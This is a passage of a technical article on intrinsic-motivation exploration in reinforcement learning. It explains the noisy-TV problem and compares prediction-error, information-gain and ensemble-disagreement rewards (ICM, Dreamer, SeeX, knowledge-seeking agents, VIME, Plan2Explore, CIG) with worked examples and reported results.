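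Like leaves in a breeze, the static on a television that is always on gives no information about the agent's action. Encoding it therefore does not reduce ICM's inverse loss, but it increases the forward loss because the next screen is unpredictable. The combined loss is lowest when the encoder discards the screen, and the agent then gets no reward for watching it.

If the picture changes only when the agent presses a button, the inverse model can detect a press from a change on the screen, so information about the screen lowers its loss. But because the encoder processes each image separately, two feature vectors can reveal a change only if different pictures have different features. The features after a press then depend on which picture came up, which the forward model cannot predict, so its prediction error remains.

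The forward loss limits how much of the picture the encoder keeps. The encoder might keep only whether the picture is bright or dark. If half the pictures are bright, brightness would reveal half of the presses and leave 1 bit of surprise per press instead of 4. Reducing the surprise to zero would remove the evidence of the press, unless the press had some other visible effect, such as a thumb moving on the remote.

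Savinov and colleagues tested ICM with several televisions, each filling the lower right quarter of the agent's view. The table gives average task scores over 30 runs in a maze where the agent always starts well away from the goal.

| Television | No curiosity | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Static, new at every step | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Static, new only after a button press | 6.1 | 5.7 |
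| One of 3 pictures after a button press | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| One of 10 pictures after a button press | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| One of 30 pictures after a button press | 6.3 | 4.9 |

Curiosity helped a little without a television and hurt with every kind of television, including static that was always on, which the encoder should have learned to ignore. The scores varied a lot between runs, by about 4 points in the first row, so the small differences mean little. In an easier version of the maze, adding a television also hurt the agent without curiosity, whose score fell from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6, presumably because a quarter of what it saw was now useless.

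The filter may let noise through partly because guessing actions often provides a poor training signal. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Ermolov and Sebe, 2020) reports that an inverse model in *Montezuma's Revenge* identified the action only about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020), which calls the noisy-TV problem the white noise problem, states that learned features avoid it "to some degree".

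### Why reconstruction stores the noise

Training a world model with a decoder tends to make its encoder keep the television's picture in the latent state. The decoder has to reproduce every pixel, and it can reproduce a random picture only if the latent state contains that picture.

A rough calculation with the Dreamer loss shows how strong this pressure is. Suppose a television fills a quarter of a 64-by-64 colour image, or 3,072 numbers, and shows one of 16 random pictures. If the latent leaves the picture out, the decoder's best output is the average of all 16. Suppose each number typically differs from that average by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a Gaussian decoder of variance 1, leaving the picture out then adds $\frac{1}{2} \times 3072 \times 0.25^2 = 96$ nats to the loss. Storing which picture it is takes 4 bits, or 2.8 nats. The KL term that acts on the encoder has a weight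 of 0.1, so the penalty for storing it is about 0.3. Static takes more bits to store because each pixel needs its own, so an encoder may leave much of it out.

Once the latent contains the picture, the prior cannot predict it. The posterior puts all its probability on the picture that appeared, while the prior gave that picture a probability of 1/16. A reward equal to the divergence between the two, like the reward for automated guided vehicles in *DREAMer-VXS*, therefore stays at 4 bits per visit.

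Burda and colleagues list leftover noise as a weakness of features from a variational autoencoder, which also trains by reconstruction. Noise can also affect rewards other than prediction error. In *Leveraging Separated World Model for Exploration in Visually Distracted Environments* (NeurIPS 2024), Huang, Wan and colleagues argue that a single world model mixes the background into its latent states, so a moving background inflates the model's estimated uncertainty even when the agent's own state has not changed. They include Plan2Explore in this criticism, although its reward, the disagreement within an ensemble, should in principle fade on pure noise.

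### Latents ordered by time

Changing what the latent contains is one way to attack the problem without changing the reward. Ermolov and Sebe train an encoder to give similar features to frames that are close in time. If $v_t$ is the feature vector of frame $t$, the encoder minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_t - v_{t+k}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{cov}(v) = I$$

where $k$ is at most 2 steps. The constraint requires each of the 32 features to vary by the same amount and to be uncorrelated with the others, which prevents the encoder from mapping every frame to one point. If a television shows a new picture at every step, features that describe the picture make neighbouring frames differ, so training favours features that change slowly, such as the agent's position. A recurrent world model then predicts the next feature vector, and its squared error is the reward.

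After 50 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, this agent scored 2,276 points, compared with 377 for RND and 161 for ICM. (RND's much higher score in its own paper came from far longer training.) The agent had the best score in four of six difficult Atari games but did badly in *Solaris*, scoring 1,268 points against 4,467 for the best competitor. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, its score fell to 0 with random features and to 397 with a world model that had no memory, although Ermolov and Sebe ran each of these variants only once.

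None of this measures resistance to a noisy TV. Ermolov and Sebe discuss one only as a thought experiment, in which the features of random pictures all converge to their average and become easy to predict. This requires the picture to change between neighbouring frames. If it stays on the screen until the agent presses a button, most neighbouring frames show the same picture, and the encoder can keep it with little added loss.

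Savinov and colleagues also use distance in time, but to compute the reward. Their agent stores observations from the current episode, and a trained network estimates whether the agent could reach the new observation from a stored one within a few steps. Only observations further away earn a bonus. A new channel is one step from the old one, so switching should earn nothing. Without a task reward, this agent scored 475 on the measure of area covered, compared with 72 for ICM. Televisions still reduced its score in the maze from the table above, from 24.7 to between 7.4 and 13.8.

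### Splitting the latent in two

Huang and colleagues keep the decoder and give the noise a place of its own. Their agent, SeeX, has two latent states. The endogenous state $s^+$ evolves according to the agent's actions, and the exogenous state $s^-$ evolves without them:

$$s^+_{t+1} \sim T_+(\cdot \mid s^+_t, a_t), \qquad s^-_{t+1} \sim T_-(\cdot \mid s^-_t)$$

Each state has a decoder that produces an image and a mask, and the masks determine which decoder supplies each part of the final image. Another loss trains $s^-$ to reconstruct the whole image by itself, which moves as much information as possible out of $s^+$. The policy receives only $s^+$, and the curiosity reward is the disagreement among five predictors that use $s^+$ as input.

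The tests used simulated robots (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm) in front of videos of moving cars. Each agent explored for up to 2 million frames without a task and then had 100,000 frames to learn one. When the task was to make the walker walk, SeeX reached 90% of an expert's score after 500,000 frames of exploration. None of the seven competing methods, which included ICM, RND and Plan2Explore, reached that score even after 2 million.

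Much of the system's performance came from separating the states. With 500,000 frames of exploration, the full system averaged 0.49 of the expert's score on the four-legged robot's tasks, compared with 0.15 without the separate states. The walker averaged 0.80 and 0.65, respectively. When the researchers replaced the driving videos with unfamiliar ones, SeeX's average on the walker tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and Plan2Explore's fell from 0.69 to 0.58.

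Huang and colleagues also compared the models' uncertainty on states that SeeX collected with the four-legged robot. The uncertainty was 0.18 for $s^+$, about 45 for $s^-$ and 1.78 for the single latent of Plan2Explore. They conclude that SeeX models the relevant dynamics more accurately. The numbers come from different latent spaces, so they are not strictly comparable, but the high value for $s^-$ fits the idea that it captured most of the unpredictable background.

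SeeX assumes that distractions do not depend on the agent's actions, and Huang and colleagues leave other cases to future work. A television that the agent can control with a remote breaks this assumption. The exogenous state receives no actions, so only the endogenous state can represent why the picture changed. The model may therefore encode part of the picture in the endogenous state, which SeeX uses to compute its reward.

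## Information gain: what it measures and how an ideal agent would use it

An encoder can filter out noise such as television static, but a curious agent is still rewarded for any noise that remains in the latent state. If the reward is information gain, the agent is rewarded only for learning how the world works. Static then gives no reward once the agent has learned that it is random, even if the latent state records every pixel.

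The measure is older than its use for curiosity. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a way to judge how much an experiment is likely to teach before anyone runs it. Let $w$ stand for the unknown rules of the world (for a learned model, its parameters) and $x$ for the next observation. The expected information gain is

$$I(x; w) = H(x) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(x \mid w)\big]$$

As in the equation from Sekar and colleagues, this is the total uncertainty about the observation minus its aleatoric part, here averaged over the rules that the agent considers possible. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity is also the expected drop in uncertainty about the rules:

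$$I(x; w) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[H(w \mid x)\big]$$

The first form lets an agent calculate the reward from its own predictions before it acts. The second shows that the reward is limited. An agent that starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about the rules can't expect to gain more than 3 bits from any amount of experience, whereas surprisal has no such limit.

After the observation, the agent can score what it learned either by the drop in the entropy of its beliefs or by the KL divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones. The two scores have the same average but can disagree about a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one of two theories, and new evidence leaves it 50% sure of each. The entropy of its beliefs has risen by 0.53 bits, so the first score is negative, while the KL divergence is 0.74 bits.

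### An unfamiliar door, one visit at a time

In the hall with four doors, a realistic agent would not know which doors hide a fixed picture and which hide a television. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to an unfamiliar door showing random pictures. It splits the other half evenly among 16 hypotheses of the form "always picture $i$", so each gets 1/32.

On the first visit, each picture has a probability of $\frac12 \times \frac1{16} + \frac1{32} = \frac1{16}$, so the total uncertainty is 4 bits. An agent that knew the door's rule would still have 4 bits of uncertainty if the door is random and none if it is fixed, an average of 2 bits. The expected gain is therefore $4 - 2 = 2$ bits.

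Suppose picture 7 appears. This rules out 15 of the fixed hypotheses and leaves "random" and "always picture 7" equally likely. The agent now knows which picture the door must always show if it is fixed, but it still gives "random" a probability of 1/2, as it did before the visit.

On the second visit, picture 7 has a probability of 17/32 and every other picture has 1/32, so the total uncertainty is 2.829 bits. Knowing the rule would still leave 2 bits on average, so the expected gain is 0.829 bits.

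| Visit | Expected surprisal (bits) | Left over if the agent knew the rule | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2.829 | 2 | 0.829 |
| Third, after the same picture twice | 0.523 | 0.235 | 0.288 |
| Third, after two different pictures | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A different picture on the second visit rules out every "always" hypothesis. After that, the information gain is zero on every visit, although the surprisal stays at 4 bits. At door T, the second picture differs from the first 15 times out of 16, and the agent has then gained 3 bits in total.

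Door U also yields 3 bits in the long run, because each repeat makes the agent surer that the picture is fixed. Door K yields nothing. Door P yields 12 bits if the agent starts with the same doubts about each of its four buttons. Information gain does not keep the agent away from a television at first, because doors U and T look identical before the first visit. The agent has to watch the television briefly to find out that there is nothing to learn from it.

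When the unknown is a continuous number, the information gain shrinks gradually. For a bent coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the first toss gives 0.28 bits and the ten-thousandth about 0.00007. Averaged over the possible biases, ten thousand tosses give the agent about 6 bits in total. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the total surprisal of those tosses is roughly 8,800 bits.

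### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists have worked out how an agent with unlimited computing power would use a reward for information gain. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and plans for the highest expected reward.

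Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes an agent that has no reward and needs no teacher, because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Reinforcement learning agents normally have to trade off exploring against exploiting what they know. Orseau pointed out in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that for this agent the two are the same.

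The 2011 agent looks for observations that it considers unlikely. Its overall prediction is a mixture of what all the hypotheses predict:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_w p(w)\, p(x \mid w)$$

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe two versions of it, one with the reward $-\log \xi(x)$, which is surprisal, and one with the reward $-\xi(x)$. The mixture's prediction of $x$ can be uncertain because the agent does not know the rules, which is represented by $p(w)$, or because the rules themselves are random, which is represented by $p(x \mid w)$. If every hypothesis is deterministic, $p(x \mid w)$ is always 0 or 1, and the only uncertainty comes from not knowing the rules. The second term of Lindley's formula is then zero, so expected surprisal equals expected information gain. In the hall, an agent that ruled out random doors from the start would expect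 4 bits of surprisal and 4 bits of information gain from its first look at an unfamiliar door.

Once the hypotheses include random environments, the two rewards differ. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent could get addicted to noise and might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced surprisal with the KL divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones, and proved that the resulting agent does not count noise as information. If all the surviving hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the static, then by Bayes' rule seeing more of it doesn't change their weights, so the agent gets no reward.

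The new agent also avoids inescapable traps. An agent rewarded for predicting well might enter one on purpose, because it can predict perfectly in a place where every observation is the same whatever it does. If a fifth door led to a blank room and locked behind the agent, a knowledge-seeker that went through would lose the 18 bits it could still gain from doors U, T and P. It can avoid the room for this reason only if its beliefs give it some warning of the lock. Orseau adds that the agent has no reason to fake its own observations, since it already knows what the fake ones would be.

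### What the proofs show, and what they assume

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarises known results showing that the surprisal-seeking agent and the KL agent are both strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. This means that the knowledge each agent can expect to gain from its own policy converges to the amount it could expect from the best possible policy.

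The KL agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. A Bayesian agent with AIXI's prior learns the value of the policy it follows, but in general it does not learn what would have happened under other policies. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a "dogmatic" prior under which any departure from a fixed routine almost certainly leads to zero reward forever. As long as a reward-seeking agent with this prior expects the routine to yield more than a small amount of reward, it keeps to the routine and never tests the belief, so it never learns that the belief is false.

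One remedy is to give the reward-seeking agent periods of curiosity. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent, which Leike and Hutter build on, compares the information it could expect to gain with a threshold that shrinks over time. When the expected gain is above the threshold, the agent seeks only information for a while. Otherwise, it pursues reward. Unlike AIXI, BayesExp comes with a guarantee that, under suitable discounting, the average gap between its value and the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment, including random ones.

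The surprisal-seeker needs a further precaution even without noise, because in this theory an environment may stop producing observations. Leike and Hutter give an example with two possible environments and two actions. The first action produces a different observation in each environment, but only with probability 0.1, and otherwise observations stop. The second produces the same observation in both with probability 0.5, and otherwise observations stop. The raw entropy scores are 0.43 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so the agent picks the second, which doesn't help it distinguish the environments. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this, because the first action then scores 1 bit and the second scores zero.

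All these guarantees require the true environment to be among the hypotheses. Leike calls this the realizable setting, in which the data come from an unknown source that belongs to a known countable class. Outside this setting, an agent can stop exploring too early. Suppose a door in the hall shows its 16 pictures in a fixed order, but the agent considers only "random" and "always picture $i$". When the second picture differs from the first, the agent becomes certain that the door is random and expects to gain no more information from it, so it leaves, even though it could have learned the door completely.

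AIXI-style agents avoid this by including every computable rule, but as a result nobody can run them exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that nearly optimal knowledge-seeking agents are "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its choice of action until it settles on a good one, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled.

### Knowledge-seekers in a small maze

In their experiments, Aslanides and colleagues replaced the enormous class of hypotheses with small ones and approximated planning by sampling 600 futures, each six steps long. The agent moved through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid and could sense only its reward and which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that paid out with probability 0.75 at each step. The size of the payout did not affect the knowledge-seeking agents' utility, but they observed whether it came. The dispenser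 therefore acted as a small noisy television, giving them 0.81 bits of surprisal per step on average.

With the first model, the agents knew the maze and were unsure only where the dispenser was. That left 100 hypotheses, or at most 6.6 bits to learn. Finding the dispenser removed this uncertainty, leaving its payouts as the only randomness. Both surprise-seeking versions stayed beside it. The KL agent had nothing more to learn, so it wandered at random and covered slightly more of the maze.

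Under the second model, the agents were unsure about every tile, including whether it was a wall and how often it might give a reward. All three agents explored more, and the KL agent now beat the other two by a wide margin. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still gaining a little information from familiar tiles at that point, because every visit refined its estimate of how often the tile gave a reward.

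The comparison, averaged over 50 runs, fairly illustrates the theory, but the dispenser is a mild trap. Aslanides and colleagues describe a stronger one, a tile that emits random observations from a large alphabet. Each observation is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring, so an agent that seeks surprisal gets "hooked on noise".

With surprisal, the researchers also had to choose a cap on the reward, because the planner needs a known range of rewards and $-\log \xi(x)$ can be arbitrarily large. Information gain has a natural cap, which is the entropy of a uniform prior.

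The experiments also show why this approach is limited to small environments. Listing every possible 6-by-6 grid of two tile types would require about 70 billion hypotheses. The second model avoids this by treating each tile separately. This works only because the researchers built in the knowledge that the world is made of tiles.

### Two quantities with one name

A Dreamer-style world model has one set of parameters rather than a list of hypotheses. Several papers call the divergence of its latent posterior from its prior, $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, information gain. This divergence measures information about the current state of the world, not about the world's rules.

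The total uncertainty about the next observation splits into three parts. With everything conditional on the agent's memory and its action,

$$H(x) = I(x; w) + I(x; z \mid w) + H(x \mid z, w)$$

The first part is parameter information, which is information about the rules. The second is state information, which is what an agent that already knows the rules learns about the current state from the observation. The third is detail missing from the latent.

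Suppose the latent in the hall stores which picture is showing, so the third part is zero. The state information then equals the leftovers column in the table of visits. At a door the agent knows to be random, this information is 4 bits on every visit, because the agent can know that a television is random without knowing what is on it now.

During training, the divergence in a world model also reflects rules the model has not yet learned, because an undertrained prior is wide too. When the posterior puts all its probability on one value of $z$, the divergence equals $-\log p(z \mid h)$, which is the surprisal of the latent. The reward therefore behaves like prediction error, although it is called information gain.

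*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) uses "information gain" for both quantities. The simpler of its two agents counts transitions in a table. Its reward is the average change that one more observation would make to its prediction of the next state. At door T, this is about a thousandth of a bit after 100 visits. The second agent uses a Dreamer model, where averaging over every possible next state would take too many passes, so its reward is the divergence of the latent posterior from the prior. At door T, this would stay at 4 bits. A difference in how the two agents explore can therefore come from the reward as well as from the learned latent states.

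In 2022, Mazzaglia and colleagues introduced latent Bayesian surprise, which is also the divergence between the posterior and the prior of a latent variable. They used the latent rather than the model's parameters because this takes much less computation. Yet they reported that their agent coped well with random transitions. That need not contradict the 4 bits at door T, because the agent is rewarded only for noise that the latent stores. Storing a television that fills a quarter of the image lowers the Dreamer loss. If the noise were a single number that varied as much as one of the television's pixel values, leaving it out would add only 0.03 nats to the loss, while storing 4 bits would add about 0.3. Training would then drop it from the latent, and the reward for it would disappear.

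### Information that never runs out

An agent lost in a building can read a sign to learn which floor it is on. It learns nothing new about how buildings work, but it needs the information to get anywhere. State information like this is often useful, but using it as a curiosity reward is a problem because the world keeps changing, so there is always more to collect.

Active inference, a framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, includes both quantities. Its agents minimise "expected free energy", which leads them to favour preferred outcomes and informative observations. The full form of expected free energy has one term for information about hidden states, often called salience, and another for information about the model's parameters, often called novelty. As an agent watches a television, the novelty term shrinks, but the salience term does not if the model treats the picture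 on the screen as a hidden state.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) tested a version with only the state term. The agent lives on a 5-by-5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners, and it dies if it runs out of energy. At every step, each source has a 20% chance of switching between full and empty. The agent knows these odds from the start, so it has no parameters to learn, but it can see whether a source is full only while standing on it.

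One step after each look, the agent is again 0.72 bits uncertain about the source, and another look removes that uncertainty, so it can gain 0.72 bits per step indefinitely by staying put. The other corner is eight steps away and would offer at most 1 bit on arrival. State information alone therefore favours staying at one source, and the active inference agent did settle close to a single source. The experiment can't show that information was the cause, because the need for food also draws the agent to that spot.

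The formula these agents use also differs from state information in that its "ambiguity" term penalises observations that would be noisy even if the agent knew the hidden state. A place with reliable observations therefore scores well on this term even if the agent has nothing left to learn there. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect the same agent to explore widely in richer worlds, where uncertainty is spread over many hidden variables.

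### Planning towards a wide prior

Sundar, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Enter the Void*, also call the divergence between a Dreamer model's posterior and prior its information gain. What their agent maximises is something else. They argue that a well-trained model makes its prior wide wherever the posterior may land far from the prior's centre, so the agent can simply look for wide priors. For a Gaussian prior with spread $\sigma_i$ in each of $k$ dimensions, their planner scores an imagined state by the entropy

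$$H = \frac{k}{2}\ln(2\pi e) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \sigma_i$$

This needs no real observation, which removes the main obstacle to using the divergence in imagined rollouts. But state information is the entropy of the prior minus the expected entropy of the posterior, and the planner uses only the entropy of the prior. It also has no term for information about the rules. The score therefore stays high indefinitely when the agent watches a noisy television whose images are recorded in the latent state.

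Sundar and colleagues acknowledge that when a single Gaussian has to cover several possible outcomes, its entropy is high even if the agent knows all of them well. Their remedy is to add the task reward, which an agent without a task could not do. The planner simulates 256 trajectories and picks the one with the best weighted average of entropy and predicted reward, and a higher-level policy adjusts the weights during the episode. They also describe the opposite failure. If some change in the world requires an action that the agent has rarely tried, the model's training data may contain no examples of that change. The prior is then narrow and wrong, so the entropy term does not steer the planner toward it.

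In simulated 3D mazes with three boxes to find, the fully trained agent finished in half the time needed by plain Dreamer, on which the method is based, according to one summary in the paper, which describes it as 50% faster. In the hardest mazes, episodes were 20% shorter on average. The mazes suit the method because each episode has a new random layout. Even a perfect model could not predict what is around the next corner, and the agent has to know that to find the boxes, so state information is worth seeking for its own sake. The divergence was also higher than in plain Dreamer, and because performance improved, the researchers interpreted this as a sign of active learning. A television would also have raised the divergence, but the tests did not include one.

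### Measuring change in the parameters

VIME, which Houthooft, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2016, is the best-known attempt to compute information gain about a neural network's parameters. Its model of the environment is a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a bell-shaped distribution instead of a single value. After every step, the agent updates these distributions with the new observation. The reward is the KL divergence of the new distributions from the old ones.

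For example, if the distribution for one weight changes from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that weight contributes 0.64 bits of information gain. Once the agent has learned how random a television's pictures are, the distributions barely change and the reward fades, however surprising each picture is.

This holds exactly only for exact Bayesian updates. VIME treats the weights as independent and approximates the update, so the agent still earns a reward if a noisy observation pushes the weights' means back and forth without improving the model. Kim and colleagues judge that information gain avoids the white noise problem more thoroughly than learned features do, but that it is hard to estimate when actions are continuous and high-dimensional.

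VIME also can compute its reward only after the real observation arrives. An agent that plans in imagination has to estimate the information gain about its model's parameters in advance, which Plan2Explore does by measuring how much several separately trained predictors disagree.

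## Ensemble disagreement in latent space

To estimate how much it would learn from an action, an agent can compare several predictors of the same outcome. If the predictors start from different random weights, training brings their predictions together where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce the predictions still depend heavily on the starting weights, so they differ. The agent can measure this disagreement before it acts because the calculation doesn't require the actual outcome.

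Ensemble disagreement comes from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples a person should label. In query by committee, a method from 1992, the program picks the examples on which a committee of models disagrees most. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses disagreement to reward an agent for exploring. Five models predict the features of the next observation, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. Each model trains on its own random resample of the agent's experience, a technique called bootstrapping, which helps keep the models from becoming identical.

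Pathak and colleagues argue that this agent will not get stuck at a noisy TV. A model that minimises squared error on random outcomes learns to predict their average. Once all five models have learned the average, their predictions match, even though each is wrong about nearly every individual outcome. To test this, the researchers built a toy world from images of handwritten digits, in which a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough transitions, disagreement was close to zero for both, but prediction error stayed higher for the 1s.

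The agent also did better than one rewarded for prediction error, both in a maze with a remote-controlled television and in Atari games that randomly repeated the player's previous action. A version rewarded for the variance of the models' errors did much worse. Two models that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions have equal errors, even though their predictions differ.

A real robot arm rewarded for disagreement touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a prediction-error agent. However, the disagreement and prediction-error agents differed in both their reward and how they optimized it. Because disagreement does not depend on the real outcome, the disagreement agent could compute directly how a small change in its action would change the reward, while the prediction-error agent had to learn by trial and error.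 In simulation, Pathak and colleagues found that the direct method alone made learning about ten times faster, so the robot result does not show how much the reward itself contributed.

### Plan2Explore step by step

The 2019 agent could use the direct method only over short horizons, because its models could not predict far ahead. Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues introduced the following year, solved this by putting the ensemble on top of a Dreamer-style world model. It works as follows:

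1. Collect a few episodes with random actions.
2. Train the world model on all stored experience.
3. Train five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the current latent state and action.
4. Generate imagined rollouts with the world model, score every step by the disagreement of the five networks, and train an exploration policy on those scores.
5. Run the policy in the real environment, store what happens, and return to step 2.

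The five networks have only two hidden layers each, so they add little computation. They do not generate the rollouts, which come from the single world model. Their only job is to indicate where that model is likely to be uncertain. If $\mu_k(s_t, a_t)$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average of all $M$ predictions, the reward is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \| \mu_k(s_t, a_t) - \bar\mu \|^2$$

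Suppose that five networks predict only the brightness of each picture in the hall with four doors, as a number between 0 and 1.

| Door | Five predictions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| U, before the first look | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.10 |
| K | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.00005 |
| T, after very many visits | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.00005 |

At door U, the average is 0.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 0.40. Dividing by four gives 0.10. The networks predict the average brightness behind doors K and T equally well, so the two doors earn the same reward, even though the picture behind door T is still unpredictable.

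Sekar and colleagues also tried having the networks predict the next latent state instead of the image features, but predicting the features worked better. The features have 1,024 entries, and the researchers suggest that the larger networks needed to predict them may explain the improvement.

### From information gain to a variance

Plan2Explore's reward approximates the information gain about the best model's parameters $w$. This gain is the total uncertainty about the next features minus the aleatoric part. Sekar and colleagues use three approximations to reduce it to the variance across the ensemble's predictions.

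The first replaces the agent's beliefs about $w$ with five points, as if one of its five networks were exactly right and each had a 20% chance of being that network. This posterior is so coarse that identifying the right network yields at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits.

The second treats each network's prediction as a Gaussian with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere. The aleatoric term is then constant and doesn't affect which action is best, which leaves only the entropy of a mixture of five Gaussians.

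That entropy has no simple formula, so the third approximation replaces it with the variance of the five means. Both increase as the means move apart. When the means are close together compared with $\sigma$, the information gain is approximately the variance divided by $2\sigma^2$, in nats, so both quantities rank actions in the same order. Once the means are so far apart that the Gaussians no longer overlap, the information gain levels off at 2.3 bits, but the variance still quadruples each time the distances between the means double.

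The derivation also shows that ensemble disagreement captures only information about the average outcome. Suppose one door always shows a grey picture and another shows a black or white one at random. Both have the same average brightness, so if every network predicts grey for both doors, the agent gets no reward for finding out which door is which.

### Results on control tasks, goals and driving

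In 2020, Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, using only images as input. Agents first explored without a task. In one test, they explored for 3.5 million steps and then had to learn each task entirely inside the world model. In another, on eight of the tasks, they explored for 1 million steps and then practised for 150,000. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Agent | 20 tasks, no practice | 8 tasks, some practice |
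|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error, in the same world model | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Disagreement, planning only one step ahead | not given | 259 |
| Dreamer, with the task reward throughout | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore scored fairly close to an agent that knew the task from the start. Its average lead over prediction error is less solid than it looks, because it scored higher in 12 of the 20 tasks and a single task, swinging up a pendulum (793 against 57), accounts for half of the difference. Planning seems to have mattered more than the choice between these rewards, since the score fell from 644 to 259 when the agent could plan only one step beyond its stored experience. Random actions did better than Plan2Explore at turning an object with a simulated finger, by 464 to 271 in the harder version. The simulated physics is deterministic, so these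 tasks did not test resistance to noise.

Exploring without a task produced a more general model. A Dreamer agent that had learned to make a simulated cheetah run forward was hardly better than random exploration when the task changed to running backward or doing flips. Plan2Explore handled all of these tasks.

Later agents used the same kind of explorer for other purposes. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) describes LEXA, in which one policy seeks disagreement in imagined rollouts and a second practises reaching the images that the first has found. A user can then specify a task with a picture of the desired result. In a simulated kitchen, LEXA reached 37.5% of the test goals, while no competing method reached 1%. Two of those methods used the same explorer and reached none, so good exploration data were not enough without a good way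 to learn from them. In a test with a robot arm and two blocks, however, removing LEXA's separate explorer kept it from discovering the more interesting tasks.

In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) applied the method in a driving simulator. Eight networks predicted the next latent sample of a DreamerV3 model, and their disagreement was the only reward for 500,000 steps in one simulated town. The researchers then froze the exploration policy and tested it on fixed routes in a second town. It completed 73.2% of attempts without a collision, a lane violation or another fault. Policies trained with random network distillation (RND) and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) in the same setting completed 55.8% and 48.6%.

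The curious driver had a reason to stay in its lane, because in these experiments an episode ended as soon as the car hit something or crossed a lane marking, and the curiosity reward ended with it. This may have favoured disagreement, which is a variance and so never negative, meaning that every additional step on the road added to the total reward. The other two rewards subtract a running average, which makes the reward negative on many steps and weakens the incentive to keep going.

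After 10,000 further steps with a task reward, the differences were smaller. In the second town, the disagreement agent was better at avoiding collisions (94.8%, against 88.8% for RND), but RND was slightly better at following the lane (95.0%, against 93.7%). The agents saw images in which the simulator had already coloured every object by type, so the images contained little of the visual noise that a real camera would record. Khanzada and Kwon present the work as evidence of transfer between towns, not as a complete driving system.

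If the agent already has a task, it may not want to learn everything. Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, argue that a robot learning to walk gains little from learning exactly how it falls. Their agent trains an ensemble of latent models that also predict rewards, and maximises

$$\mu_G + \beta \sigma_G$$

where $\mu_G$ is the average return that the ensemble predicts and $\sigma_G$ is the spread of those predictions. With a positive $\beta$, the agent favours actions whose long-term return might turn out to be high. Disagreement about a television then counts only as far as it affects the predicted return. On average, the agent needed over 20% less experience than its competitors by the researchers' measure of sample efficiency, but it gives up the general-purpose model that Plan2Explore was designed to learn.

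### Counting the same gap twice

Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, and its five ensemble networks do not learn during a rollout. If the agent imagines walking back and forth past the same uncertain junction, every pass earns the full reward, even though the agent would learn most of what there is to learn from the first pass in the real environment.

*CIG*, a 2026 paper by Tim Joseph and colleagues at two research institutions in Karlsruhe, addresses this with a reward called conditional information gain. It starts from the information that a whole rollout would provide, which splits into one term per step:

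$$I(w; s_{1:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(w; s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Each term measures what step $t$ would teach an agent that had already learned from the earlier steps. To estimate it, the method compares the pattern of disagreement at different steps. Let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between network $k$'s prediction at step $t$ and the ensemble's average. The overlap between steps $j$ and $t$ is

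$$C_{jt} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_k^{(j)} \cdot \delta_k^{(t)}$$

The diagonal entry $C_{tt}$ is the ordinary disagreement at step $t$. An off-diagonal entry is large when the same networks deviate in the same direction at both steps, in which case the outcome of one step would largely settle the other. The policy maximises

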